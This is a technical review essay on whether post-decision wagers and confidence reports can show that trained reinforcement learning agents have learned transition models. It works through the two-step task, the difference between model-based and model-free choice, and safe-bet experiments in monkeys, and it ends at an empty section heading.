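# Whether confidence reports reveal learned world models in trained reinforcement learning agents

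## Transition models, values and policies in a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error from rewards. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. Researchers can also let a trained agent bet on its own decisions. After choosing, it either stakes reward on having chosen well or takes a small guaranteed reward. An agent that accepts the stake mostly when its choice was good may have learned how its environment works. But it may only have learned how often its choices earn rewards, which it can do without learning how its actions affect the environment.

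The difference matters most when rewards change. An agent that has learned where each action leads can immediately plan a new course, whereas an agent that has learned only how much reward each action used to earn has to try the actions again.

### States, values and policies

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. A *state* is the environment's situation at a given moment, an *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a *reward* is a number the environment returns. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. The agent doesn't control these probabilities, but it does control its *policy*, the rule that maps its observations to actions or action probabilities. A *transition model* is an agent's learned estimate of the transition probabilities,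 and whether a given agent has one is in dispute.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total future reward the agent expects from that state onwards. Actions have values too:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over all next states, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. An agent with a transition model can compute the right-hand side when it chooses and take the action with the highest result, which is called *model-based* choice. A *model-free* agent chooses using stored values or action tendencies. In Q-learning, for instance, the agent stores Q(s, a) and, after every step, moves it a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it reached. This procedure doesn't use the transition probabilities explicitly. They still affect the stored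 values, because next states that occur more often weigh more in the average, but their effect is mixed with that of the rewards.

Jensen compared such agents in a small grid world. The model-based agent needed less experience to find a good policy but more computing time per episode. Jensen then moved the goal partway through training. The model-based agent adapted quickly when given the new rewards, and so did an agent with a *successor representation*, which stores how often the agent is likely to visit each state after each other state under its current policy and multiplies those expected visits by the rewards. This third agent chooses actions without simulating their outcomes. Its expected visits depend on both the transition probabilities and its policy, and in other layouts Jensen found that it kept to a poor route because its old policy rarely went near the new reward. Quick adaptation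 to new rewards is therefore weaker evidence for a transition model than it seems.

Many trained agents have an *actor-critic* design, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates value. Training makes an action more probable if it was followed by more reward than the critic had estimated, and less probable if it was followed by less. This does not require a transition model. The log probability of a sequence of states and actions is the sum of the log probabilities of its transitions and actions. The transition terms do not depend on the network's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient used in training. An actor-critic agent may still learn a transition model, but the algorithm does not explicitly train it to do so.

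### An example environment

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained an agent on a version of the two-step task, which the next section covers. The environment is small enough to work through by hand. Each trial starts in state S1, where the agent picks action a1 or a2. Action a1 leads to state S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25; for a2, these probabilities are reversed. One of S2 and S3 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. At the start of each ten-trial episode, the environment randomly chooses which of the two states has the higher reward probability, while the transition probabilities stay the same throughout.

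| Action in S1 | Chance of reaching S2 | Chance of reaching S3 | Chance of reward if S2 is the better state | Chance of reward if S3 is the better state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last two columns follow from the rest. If S2 is the better state, a1 earns a reward with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. (Wang and colleagues print 0.9 and 0.1 as the expected values of a1 and a2, but those are the values of S2 and S3.)

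### How a network with fixed weights adapts

No fixed preference for a1 or a2 does better than chance here, because the better state changes from episode to episode. The agent has to find out which state is better in each episode, and Wang and colleagues' agent does so after its training has stopped. It is a recurrent neural network, a network whose activity at one step feeds into its activity at the next. An actor-critic algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) over many training episodes, and Wang and colleagues then freeze them. The network still receives the current state, its last action and the last reward at every step. These inputs change its activity, which changes its action probabilities. The activity returns to its initial value at the start of each new episode.

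In a simpler experiment in the same work, Wang and colleagues trained a network for 20,000 episodes on a choice between two options with unknown reward probabilities, then tested it on 300 new episodes with the learning rate at zero. It lost less reward to poor choices than two standard hand-designed algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for the problem. When they removed the reward from its inputs, performance fell to chance. Since its weights were fixed during testing, the network must have adapted through changes in its activity.

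In the example environment, the state that gives more reward varies between episodes, so the network has to represent it in its activity. The 0.75 is the same in every episode, so slow training can build it, or something that does the same job, into the weights, and the network never has to revise it after training.

What an ideal agent would carry in its activity is a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden facts of the task, given everything observed so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the general rule for updating it after action a and a new observation o′:

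b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief b. The factor O(o′ | s′) then weights each candidate state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and a final division makes the probabilities add up to one.

As written, the rule uses the transition probabilities, but an agent in the example environment can have good beliefs without knowing them. The agent sees whether it is in S2 or S3, and the only hidden fact, which of the two is better, is fixed for the whole episode. The chance of arriving in S2 is the same whichever state is better, so it cancels out of the calculation. Let b be the probability that S2 is the better state, starting at 0.5. A reward in S2 raises b to 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99.

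Transition probabilities come in only when the agent turns its belief into a choice. Write p for the probability that a1 leads to S2, which is also the probability that a2 leads to S3. Then

Q(a1) − Q(a2) = 0.8 × (2p − 1) × (2b − 1)

With p at 0.75 and b at 1, this gives 0.4, the gap between 0.70 and 0.30 in the table. But the better action depends only on the sign of the expression, which is the same for every p above 0.5, so an agent that estimated p at 0.6 would choose exactly as well as one that estimated it correctly. An agent with no estimate of p would also choose as well if it had a habit of picking a1 after a reward in S2 or no reward in S3, and a2 in the opposite cases, as long as it added up these results over the episode. This habit could be called a very crude transition model, since it links a1 with S2, but it is not an estimate of 0.75.

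Real networks may not represent the ideal belief state either. Lambrechts and colleagues found that as recurrent networks learned action values, their activity shared more information with the correct beliefs about facts that mattered for reward. But *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks trained on reward alone can act almost optimally even when their activity doesn't match the compact belief state sufficient for the task.

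### What "world model" means

People usually call a learned picture of the environment a *world model*, but they use the term for quite different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says the field has no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Much of the term's current popularity comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber split an agent into a large network that learns to represent and predict the environment and a small controller that learns to act with its help. The world model in such an agent is a known, separate part. Agents like the one Wang and colleagues trained were not designed with such a part, so it is unclear whether they have a world model and, if so, where it is.

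Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's transition function with bounded error. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, write that the term usually means a learned transition function and a reward predictor in model-based reinforcement learning, and that other researchers now apply it to general-purpose simulators.

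*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a looser definition that drops the requirement about actions and leaves their effects to future work. It only requires a network to represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, as when a robot vacuum cleaner's network represents where it is on a floor plan. The network in the example environment receives the current state as an input, so anyone could read "S2" off its activity. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by asking whether an equally simple function of the input would have done as well. A belief about which state gives more reward is a better candidate, because it combines states and rewards over several trials. It might well count as a world model in the looser sense, even though it would contain nothing about where a1 leads.

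The question about betting concerns the effects of actions, so "world model" below means a transition model unless another sense is stated.

### Encoded, used and reportable models

Even when "transition model" has a fixed meaning, saying that an agent "has" one can mean that someone could recover the model from the agent, that the agent's choices depend on it, or that the agent can report it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

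A model is *encoded* if it can be recovered from the agent's behaviour or its internal activity. Richens and colleagues prove that transition probabilities can be estimated from the behaviour of agents that take a goal as input, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and that succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent across many such goals. Their method gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's first action shows which way is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices yields the estimate. If the agent handles sequences of up to n sub-goals with a failure rate δ relative to the best agent, the error in the recovered probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.75 and δ = 0, this bound falls to 0.05 at n = 151. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*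 (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and do not see the whole state.

These theorems depend on the agent having a variety of goals. The agent in the example environment pursues a single goal, reward, and its best choices are the same for every p above 0.5, so nobody could infer from them that p is 0.75. Richens and colleagues similarly prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, its policy puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent might still have a model in its network, but its choices would not reveal it.

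The other way to look for an encoded model is with a *probe*, a simple function that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activity. Probes suit facts that vary, but the 0.75 is constant in the example environment, so a probe that ignored the network and always output 0.75 would be right every time. Training the probe to predict the chances of S2 and S3 after the chosen action hardly helps, because those depend only on whether the action was a1 or a2. The network obviously represents its own action, so the probe could work out the chances from that alone.

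An agent *uses* a model if its choices causally depend on it. Li and colleagues describe a simple case in which a network encodes a world model without using it. The model is in one part of the network's activity, and the output depends only on the other part. A probe would find the model, but deleting it would not change the output. Showing that a model is used therefore requires intervening on it. Li and colleagues cite a text-generating network in which a single unit tracked whether a product review was favourable. Researchers could make the network write negative or positive text by fixing that unit's value. The equivalent experiment here would alter whatever seemed to represent "a1 leads to S2" and check whether the agent's choices changed accordingly.

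An agent can use a transition model during training but not when it acts afterward. In Dyna, an architecture Jensen describes, a learned transition model generates imaginary experience and a model-free policy trains on it. Removing the model after training would not change any of the policy's choices.

A model is *reportable* if the agent has some output that expresses it. An accurate report about the effects of several actions is good evidence that the agent encodes a model, because the model can be recovered from the report, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to choose actions. Kuo and colleagues built an agent in which one component learns to predict the next observation and reward from a compact summary of the past, and a separate policy network chooses actions from the same summary. The predictions amount to a report on transitions, but the policy network never receives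 them and learns by an ordinary model-free method.

Conversely, an agent may encode a model, and perhaps even use it, but be unable to report it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep networks often contain internal models that track real regularities, but that what they learn tends to be fragmented and not to match the variables a person would use to describe the same system. Such a network might have no single quantity corresponding to the 0.75. Wang and colleagues' agent has a more basic limitation because it outputs only action probabilities and a value estimate. A researcher who wants its forecast of the next state must add another output or offer it a bet whose reward depends on which state comes next.

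## The two-step task as a test for a transition model

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to infer, from choices alone, whether a person or an animal chooses with a transition model or from stored values. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with 17 volunteers, who played 201 trials each. A trial began with a choice between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second-stage state 70% of the time (a *common* transition) and to the other symbol's state 30% of the time (a *rare* transition). There the volunteer chose again, between two options that paid money with different probabilities. The transition probabilities stayed the same, but the four reward probabilities drifted slowly and independently, so the volunteers had to keep learning which state was worth reaching.

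The example environment from the previous section is a simplified version of this task. Its common transitions have a probability of 0.75, and the reward depends only on which second-stage state the agent reaches.

### Stay probabilities

Suppose an agent in the example environment values everything at 0.5 before a trial and moves a value halfway towards each new result. On that trial it picks a1, a rare transition takes it to S3, and it gets a reward there.

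A simple model-free agent credits the action it took. Q(a1) rises to 0.75, Q(a2) stays at 0.5, and the agent repeats a1. A model-based agent credits the state, so V(S3) rises to 0.75 and V(S2) stays at 0.5. At the next choice it computes

Q(a1) = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.5625

Q(a2) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.6875

and switches to a2, the action that usually leads to S3. The same reward has pushed the two agents in opposite directions. After a common transition they would have agreed.

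| What followed a1 | Simple model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| S2 (common), reward | Repeats a1 | Repeats a1 |
| S2 (common), no reward | Switches to a2 | Switches to a2 |
| S3 (rare), reward | Repeats a1 | Switches to a2 |
| S3 (rare), no reward | Switches to a2 | Repeats a1 |

Researchers can't see a volunteer's stored values, so they count choices. The *stay probability* is the proportion of trials on which the agent repeats its previous first-stage choice, and researchers calculate it separately for each row of the table. They then look for two effects. The *main effect of reward* is how much more often the agent stays after a reward than after no reward, averaged over common and rare transitions. The *interaction* of reward with transition type is the difference that a reward makes after common transitions minus the difference it makes after rare ones:

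[P(stay | common, reward) − P(stay | common, no reward)] − [P(stay | rare, reward) − P(stay | rare, no reward)]

Real agents choose with some randomness. If an agent stays with probability 0.8 where the table has "repeats" and 0.2 where it has "switches", the model-free column gives a main effect of 0.6 and no interaction, while the model-based column gives no main effect and an interaction of 1.2.

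Daw and colleagues' volunteers showed both effects. The estimated effect of reward was positive for 14 of the 17 volunteers, and the estimated interaction was positive for 10. In a fitted hybrid that mixes model-based and model-free values, the median volunteer gave 39% of the weight to the model-based ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which neuroscientists had linked to model-free learning, reflected both kinds of learning, in about the proportions that best fitted each person's choices.

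The main effect of reward is not conclusive evidence of model-free choice. Morris and Cushman (2019) explain in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that a person might use a model to pick a whole sequence of actions, such as "left, then right", and carry it out without paying attention to the state in between. A reward would then make the whole sequence more attractive whatever the transition, so the person would repeat the first action, as a model-free learner does. Morris and Cushman changed the rewards so that using sequences could no longer imitate model-free learning, and found that people still showed the model-free pattern, along with signs of using sequences. But the claim that trained networks have transition models rests on the interaction, which has its own problems.

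### A trained network with the model-based pattern

Wang and colleagues applied the stay-probability analysis to the recurrent network described in the previous section. A model-free algorithm had set its weights, but its stay probabilities matched the model-based column of the table, with no sign of the model-free one. (Their text gives a2 leading to S3 as an example of a rare transition. With their probabilities, it is a common one.)

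By the usual standards of neuroscience, model-free training had produced model-based choice. Wang and colleagues called this surprising, but pointed out that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state can produce the same pattern. They wrote that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". They thought that training on a more diverse set of tasks might produce something more explicitly model-based, and cited recurrent networks that had learned to approximate a planning method after training on random mazes. In general, they expected networks like theirs to end up in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based learning.

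Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) were less careful in *Been There, Done That*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They wrote that the earlier network had learned to carry out model-based control, and did not mention the suspicion. In their own experiment, they gave a similar network a long-term memory that stored its past activity together with a cue. They trained it on a version of the two-step task in which the better second-stage state had a 10% chance of changing on every trial. In the second half of each block of 100 trials, each trial showed a cue from an earlier trial, and the agent was certain to get the same reward as on that trial if it reached the same second-stage state.

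Ritter and colleagues fitted the agent's choices with a mixture of four strategies: model-free and model-based learning from the previous trial, and model-free and model-based learning from an earlier trial recalled from a cue. On trials without cues, the best fit combined the two strategies that learned from the previous trial. On cued trials, it also included the model-based strategy that learned from the recalled trial. Such a fit can only divide choices among the strategies that the researchers include. None of the four was a fixed rule that goes straight from second-stage states and rewards to actions, so if the agent had been following such a rule, the fit would probably have counted its choices as model-based.

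According to Jensen, a 2018 version of Wang and colleagues' network, proposed as a model of the prefrontal cortex, could explain model-based behaviour in the two-step task, among other findings. Jensen also describes a later network that uses a learned model of the environment to generate imagined experience. This experience changes the network's policy through its activity rather than its weights. The researchers gave this network a model to use, so nobody has to infer from its choices that it has one.

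### A fixed rule that makes the same choices

The table above describes choices as repeating or switching, which hides how simple the model-based column is. After a reward in S3, the model-based agent picks a2. If a1 had led it to S3 this counts as a switch, and if a2 had led it there it counts as a stay, but the agent does the same thing in both cases. Starting from equal values, its next choice depends only on the state it reached and the reward it got:

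- after a reward in S2 or no reward in S3, choose a1
- after a reward in S3 or no reward in S2, choose a2

This *state-and-reward rule* is the habit from the previous section, applied to the latest trial alone.

The rule doesn't depend on the first action, so an agent can follow it without knowing whether the last transition was common or rare. Only the researcher uses transition types, when sorting the trials.

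This is the basis of the main objection to reading a transition model off the interaction:

1. An agent that follows the state-and-reward rule shows the interaction and no main effect of reward.
2. In Wang and colleagues' environment, the transition probabilities are the same in every episode, so the rule works equally well in every episode.
3. The rule earns nearly as much reward as any agent could.
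4. Training on reward could therefore build the rule, or something like it, into the network's weights without giving the network an estimate of the transition probabilities.
5. So the interaction doesn't show that the network has a transition model.

The third step is easy to check. Whichever second-stage state the agent visits, the result correctly identifies the better state with probability 0.9. An agent following the rule therefore picks the better action 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66 per trial. An agent that always knew the better state would earn 0.70, and one that guessed would earn 0.50. Over a ten-trial episode that begins with a guess, an agent following the rule averages about 0.64 per trial, and one with the ideal belief state averages about 0.67. As the previous section showed, even the ideal agent doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities.

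Before Wang and colleagues published their result, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had simulated both kinds of habit in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. Their simplified task is close to the example environment. Common transitions have a probability of 0.8, each second-stage state offers a single option, and the states' reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 swap every 50 trials. They ran each simulated agent for ten sessions of 10,000 trials.

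Their "reward-as-cue" agent learns the state-and-reward rule through ordinary model-free learning. It treats the first choice as four different situations, depending on which second-stage state it last visited and whether it got a reward there, and it stores a value for each action in each situation. These values come to favour the actions in the rule, and they don't need to change when the other second-stage state becomes the better one. The agent showed a strong interaction. When the agents' settings were tuned to maximise reward, it also earned more than the simple model-free agents.

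Akam and colleagues distinguished the reward-as-cue agent from the model-based agent by measuring how well events several trials back predicted each choice. The influence of past trials faded gradually for the model-based agent, whereas only the most recent trial affected the reward-as-cue agent. But their "latent-state" agent also showed the gradual fading and the interaction, and it earned about as much as the model-based agent. The latent-state agent has a belief about which second-stage state is better and uses a fixed rule to choose based on that belief. After each trial, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, allowing for a small chance that the states have swapped.

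Akam and colleagues could still tell the latent-state and model-based agents apart by fitting both to the simulated choices and seeing which fitted better. They found only small differences, and warned that real experiments would have less data and that real subjects might mix strategies. It is also unclear what such a fit detects, because the two agents differ in how they learn about rewards. Their model-based agent changes only the value of the state it has just visited, while their latent-state agent treats a reward in one state as evidence against the other. A model-based agent could also learn about rewards in the latent-state way.

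If it did, the transition probabilities would be very hard to recover from its choices. Agents in these simulations mostly choose by a *softmax* rule, which makes an action more likely the greater its advantage in value, with a parameter β that sets how consistently the agent picks the better one. In the example environment, the probability of choosing a1 would then depend on

β × 0.8 × (2p − 1) × (2b − 1)

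where p is again the agent's estimate of the probability that a1 leads to S2, and b its belief that S2 is the better state. An agent with p = 0.75 and β = 4 would choose exactly like one with p = 0.6 and β = 10. An agent with no p at all, but a habit of the right strength, would choose like both of them.

### Making planning pay

Training on reward favours planning only where planning brings more reward, and in the original two-step task it doesn't. In Akam and colleagues' simulations of the task, a simple model-free agent got a reward on 55.8% of trials and a model-based agent on 55.7%, against 50% for random choice. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated agents that mixed model-based and model-free values in different proportions, over a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. They found almost no relation between the model-based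 share and the reward earned.

Kool and colleagues traced this to several features of the task. The reward probabilities stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so two options differ by only about 1/6 on average, and they drift slowly enough for model-free learning to track them. Rare transitions often take a planner to a state it was trying to avoid. The second choice makes the first one matter less, because both second-stage states are likely to contain a fairly good option. A single win or loss is also weak evidence about an option's reward probability. When they designed a task in which planning earned more reward, people relied on planning more.

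Kool and colleagues point out that the original task can still measure how much a person plans. People come to the task already able to plan, and may do so even when it gains them nothing. A network trained from scratch on the task has only the abilities that its training produces, so whether planning increases reward matters much more.

Wang and colleagues therefore used a version meant to make model-based choice more useful, with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and no second choice that affects the reward. But these changes also make the state-and-reward rule more useful. In the original task, a reward in a state is weak evidence of which first action is better, and the reward-as-cue agent showed only a weak interaction. The connection is strong and easy to learn in the simplified task. Akam and colleagues warned that such changes would give subjects better evidence of the regularity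 that habits like this rule exploit.

The changes also create a statistical artefact. In the simplified task, Akam and colleagues found an interaction even for the simplest model-free agent, which ignores transitions. To see how this can happen in the example environment, suppose S2 is the better state. After a1, the correct choice, 90% of trials end in either a rewarded common transition (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or an unrewarded rare one (0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225). After a2, only 10% do. The agent therefore chose correctly on most trials of these two types, often because it already valued a1 much more highly, and it will probably choose a1 again for the same reason.

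Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the artefact in the simplified task. The corrected analysis doesn't rule out the state-and-reward rule, which still looks model-based. The artefact alone is unlikely to explain Wang and colleagues' result, because a simple model-free agent would also have shown a main effect of reward.

Akam and colleagues doubted that such habits explain most of the human results, because experimenters usually tell people how the transitions work and people play only about 200 trials, which leaves little time to discover a shortcut. Neither reason applies to a trained network, which gets no instructions about the transitions and has many episodes in which to learn whatever earns reward. Long practice may produce such habits even in people. After extensive training, their apparently model-based choices persist during a demanding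 second task that would disrupt them without that training, and Akam and colleagues suggest that a habit based on a latent state may have replaced planning.

The problem of inferring mechanisms from choices has also come up with language models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examined Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Those researchers had proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. On the two-step task, language models without that training matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur when they were given only information about the task's structure. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a match in behaviour doesn't show that a model works the way people do. They were asking about human likeness rather than transition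 models, but they reject the same kind of inference from behaviour to mechanism.

### Beliefs without a transition model

What the network must remember could also explain Wang and colleagues' result. In *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) treated learning a new task as working out which task the agent is in, and gave their agent a separate network that learned to estimate this from labels available only during training. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) argued that ordinary recurrent agents do much the same without a separate network, and that their activity serves as a belief state.

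Alver and Precup tested this by comparing an ordinary recurrent agent with one whose memory they erased after every attempt at a task. They told the agent with erased memory which task it was in from the second attempt onwards. The agents performed alike in two small environments. One was a choice between two options, only one of which ever gave a reward, and the other was a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. In the choice between two options, both agents averaged 9.5 rewards in ten attempts. Any agent that guesses once and then remembers which option gives rewards will average the same, so the result suggests that the recurrent agent remembered which task it was in, but it gives little idea of the form that memory took.

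They then applied the idea to the two-step task but ran no experiment on it. They argued that an agent must model the transition probabilities, the observations and the rewards to compute accurate beliefs, so one should expect model-based behaviour. The general rule for updating beliefs contains the transition probabilities, but these probabilities cancel out in Wang and colleagues' environment, as the previous section showed. Akam and colleagues' latent-state agent is a counterexample. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and its choices look model-based, but it contains no estimate of the transition probabilities.

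The argument would be much stronger if the transitions differed between episodes. The agent would then have to work out where a1 usually leads as well as which state is better, and each arrival in S2 or S3 would be evidence about the transitions. The belief-state reading makes it plausible that Wang and colleagues' network tracks which state is better, but does not establish how the network uses that information to choose an action.

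### What the rule reflects about the environment

Those who think the network has a world model can reasonably reply that the state-and-reward rule depends on the transition probabilities. Choosing a1 after a reward in S2 works only because a1 usually leads to S2, and if Wang and colleagues had trained the network with those probabilities reversed, the opposite rule would have worked. The network has therefore learned something about the effects of its actions, even if it learned this as a habit.

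Akam and colleagues accept part of this. They call the latent-state representation "a form of world model" because it lets an agent approximate the results of planning without simulating the outcomes of its actions, and they compare it to the successor representation. They also treat model-free and model-based learning as the ends of a spectrum. But they don't classify the latent-state agent as model-based, because it has no model that predicts the next state from the chosen action.

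The reply does support the claim that the network's policy reflects the structure of its training environment. Someone who knew how the rewards worked, and that training had made the network good at earning them, could infer from its choices that a1 leads to S2 more often than not. In that very limited sense the network encodes a fact about transitions. But its choices reveal nothing more precise about the probability, as the previous section explained. (A bet on reward would at least add a number to the choice, and a later section asks what that number depends on.)

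None of this shows that the network has an estimate of the transition probabilities, or that its choices depend on one. If a policy that reflects the transitions in training were enough to show a transition model, almost any well-trained agent would have one. Even a Q-learning agent would, since its stored values also depend on the transition probabilities.

The distinction matters when the transitions change. If a1 began to lead to S3 and a2 to S2, each with probability 0.75, an agent that updated its estimates of the transition probabilities could adjust. An agent that kept following the state-and-reward rule would pick the worse action 90% of the time and earn 0.34 per trial, less than it would earn by guessing. For this reason, Akam and colleagues proposed reversing the transitions during the task. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* and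 *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) have since used tasks with changing transitions, the latter with several kinds of trained agent.

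## What a confidence report or a safe bet measures

Choices in the two-step task show which action an agent prefers, but not the probability it assigns to that action succeeding. Researchers can estimate that probability, or at least bound it, by asking for a confidence rating or offering a bet. The event that decides the bet determines what the probability refers to, and the payoffs affect how accurately researchers can estimate it.

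### Ratings, stakes and safe options

A *rating* is the most direct kind of report. After making a decision, a person states the chance that it was right or picks a point on a scale. Ratings are easy to collect, but the person must understand the question, and the answer usually has no consequences for them.

A *stake* gives the report consequences. The subject makes a decision, then chooses how much to risk on it before finding out whether it was right. In some of the experiments reviewed in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024), people stake £1 or £2 on what they think they saw. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes monkeys that staked a large or small number of video tokens on each answer and periodically exchanged the tokens for food.

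A *safe option*, or safe bet, offers a small certain reward in place of the uncertain reward for a decision. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, gave this option to two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of moving dots and judged which of two opposite directions they were moving in overall. Kiani and Shadlen varied the difficulty by changing how many dots moved together and by showing the dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds. After a delay, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink, and a wrong one earned nothing and led to a brief time-out. On a random half of the trials, the safe option appeared as a third target during the delay, at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at it always earned a smaller drink, on average 0.79 times the size of the drink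 for a correct answer.

While the dots were moving, the monkey couldn't know whether it would get the safe option, so it had a reason to decide on a direction every time. This is why Kiani and Shadlen call the design a form of *post-decision wagering*, a term that also covers staking something on a decision. A monkey that takes the safe option never reports its decision, so nobody can check whether that decision was right. Kiani and Shadlen therefore compared the monkeys' accuracy on trials where they turned down the safe option with their accuracy on trials where it wasn't offered.

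The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials without the offer, at almost every level of difficulty. A monkey that judged only how hard the display was wouldn't show this pattern, because it would have no reason to opt out of one trial rather than another of the same difficulty. The improvement also appeared when Kiani and Shadlen repeated identical dot patterns, so part of the variation in confidence must have come from the monkeys themselves.

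Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, where activity rises or falls as evidence for one of the answers accumulates. The monkey was more likely to take the safe option if this activity was at an intermediate level shortly before the option appeared. A simple model reproduced the behaviour. In the model, evidence accumulates over time, and the monkey opts out if its probability of being correct, given the evidence and the time taken, is below a criterion. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, later found that shortly before the monkey reports its choice, neurons in the same area carry information about whether that choice is correct.

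NeuroGym's *PostDecisionWager* task adapts this design for artificial agents. The agent makes a perceptual judgment and, on a random half of the trials, can take a small guaranteed reward instead. The documentation cites Kiani and Shadlen's paper.

### When an agent should take the safe bet

Suppose a decision pays a prize R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the agent puts the probability of success at q. The decision is then worth qR on average. A *risk-neutral* agent, which cares only about average reward, takes a safe payment s when

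s > qR, or equivalently q < s / R

At Kiani and Shadlen's average ratio, the threshold for q is 0.79, ignoring time-outs. If a failure also brings a penalty c, the decision has an expected value of qR − (1 − q)c, and the threshold becomes (s + c) / (R + c). A time-out as bad as losing a tenth of the prize would raise the threshold to about 0.81.

An agent's response to a single payment only puts a bound on q. An agent that refuses 0.79 of the prize must put q at 0.79 or more, but q could be 0.80 or 0.99. To locate q, a researcher has to vary s, keep everything else the agent knows the same, and find the payment at which the agent switches from refusing to accepting. If each offer halves the remaining range, seven offers locate q to within 0.01. If the agent chooses somewhat randomly, the researcher needs many trials at each payment to find the one it takes half the time. This is easier with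 a trained network than with a monkey, because the researcher can restore the network's activity to what it was before an offer and then make a different one. But the network must have learned what the different payments mean.

The switching point equals qR only if the agent is risk-neutral and the payment and the prize would arrive at the same time. Suppose instead that an agent values a reward of x at √x, so doubling a reward less than doubles its value to the agent. This agent takes the payment when √s > q√R. With R = 1 and q = 0.8, it switches at s = 0.64, and a researcher who assumed it was risk-neutral would wrongly conclude that q was 0.64.

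Discounting has a similar effect. If the prize R arrives d steps later than the safe payment s, an agent with discount factor γ takes the payment when s > γᵈqR. With γ = 0.9 and d = 2, an agent with q = 0.8 switches when the payment is about 0.65R. Training on average reward gives an agent no reason to dislike risk, but reinforcement learning agents often discount later rewards, so the researcher has to allow for the delay.

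An option that earns no reward can still be worth taking if it avoids a delay. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, simulated an experiment in which monkeys could give an "uncertain" response. This response earned no food, but it avoided the 20-second time-out that followed a wrong answer. Food per minute was highest when the simulated animal had an intermediate tendency to give the "uncertain" response, so the response was indirectly rewarded.

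An agent that is still learning may also refuse a safe payment to gain information. Suppose the agent in the example environment can take 0.60 on any trial, but if it does, it doesn't see what its action would have led to. On the first trial of an episode, its chance of a reward is only 0.50. If it takes the safe payment on all ten trials, it earns 6.0. If it guesses once and then follows the state-and-reward rule, it averages about 0.64 per trial and earns about 6.4. It should therefore refuse the first offer, even though under the simple threshold it would accept.

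Suppose a stake of x wins x when a decision is right and loses x when it is wrong. If q is the probability that the decision is right, the average return is (2q − 1)x. A risk-neutral agent should choose the largest stake whenever q is above 0.5, so it would stake the same at 0.51 as at 0.99. People who stake less when they are only fairly sure are showing their attitude to losses as well as their confidence. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, found signs of loss aversion in people's stakes. In the experiments in *'Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!'*, people bet more after losing streaks, but their confidence ratings were generally higher after wins.

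### Calibration and sensitivity

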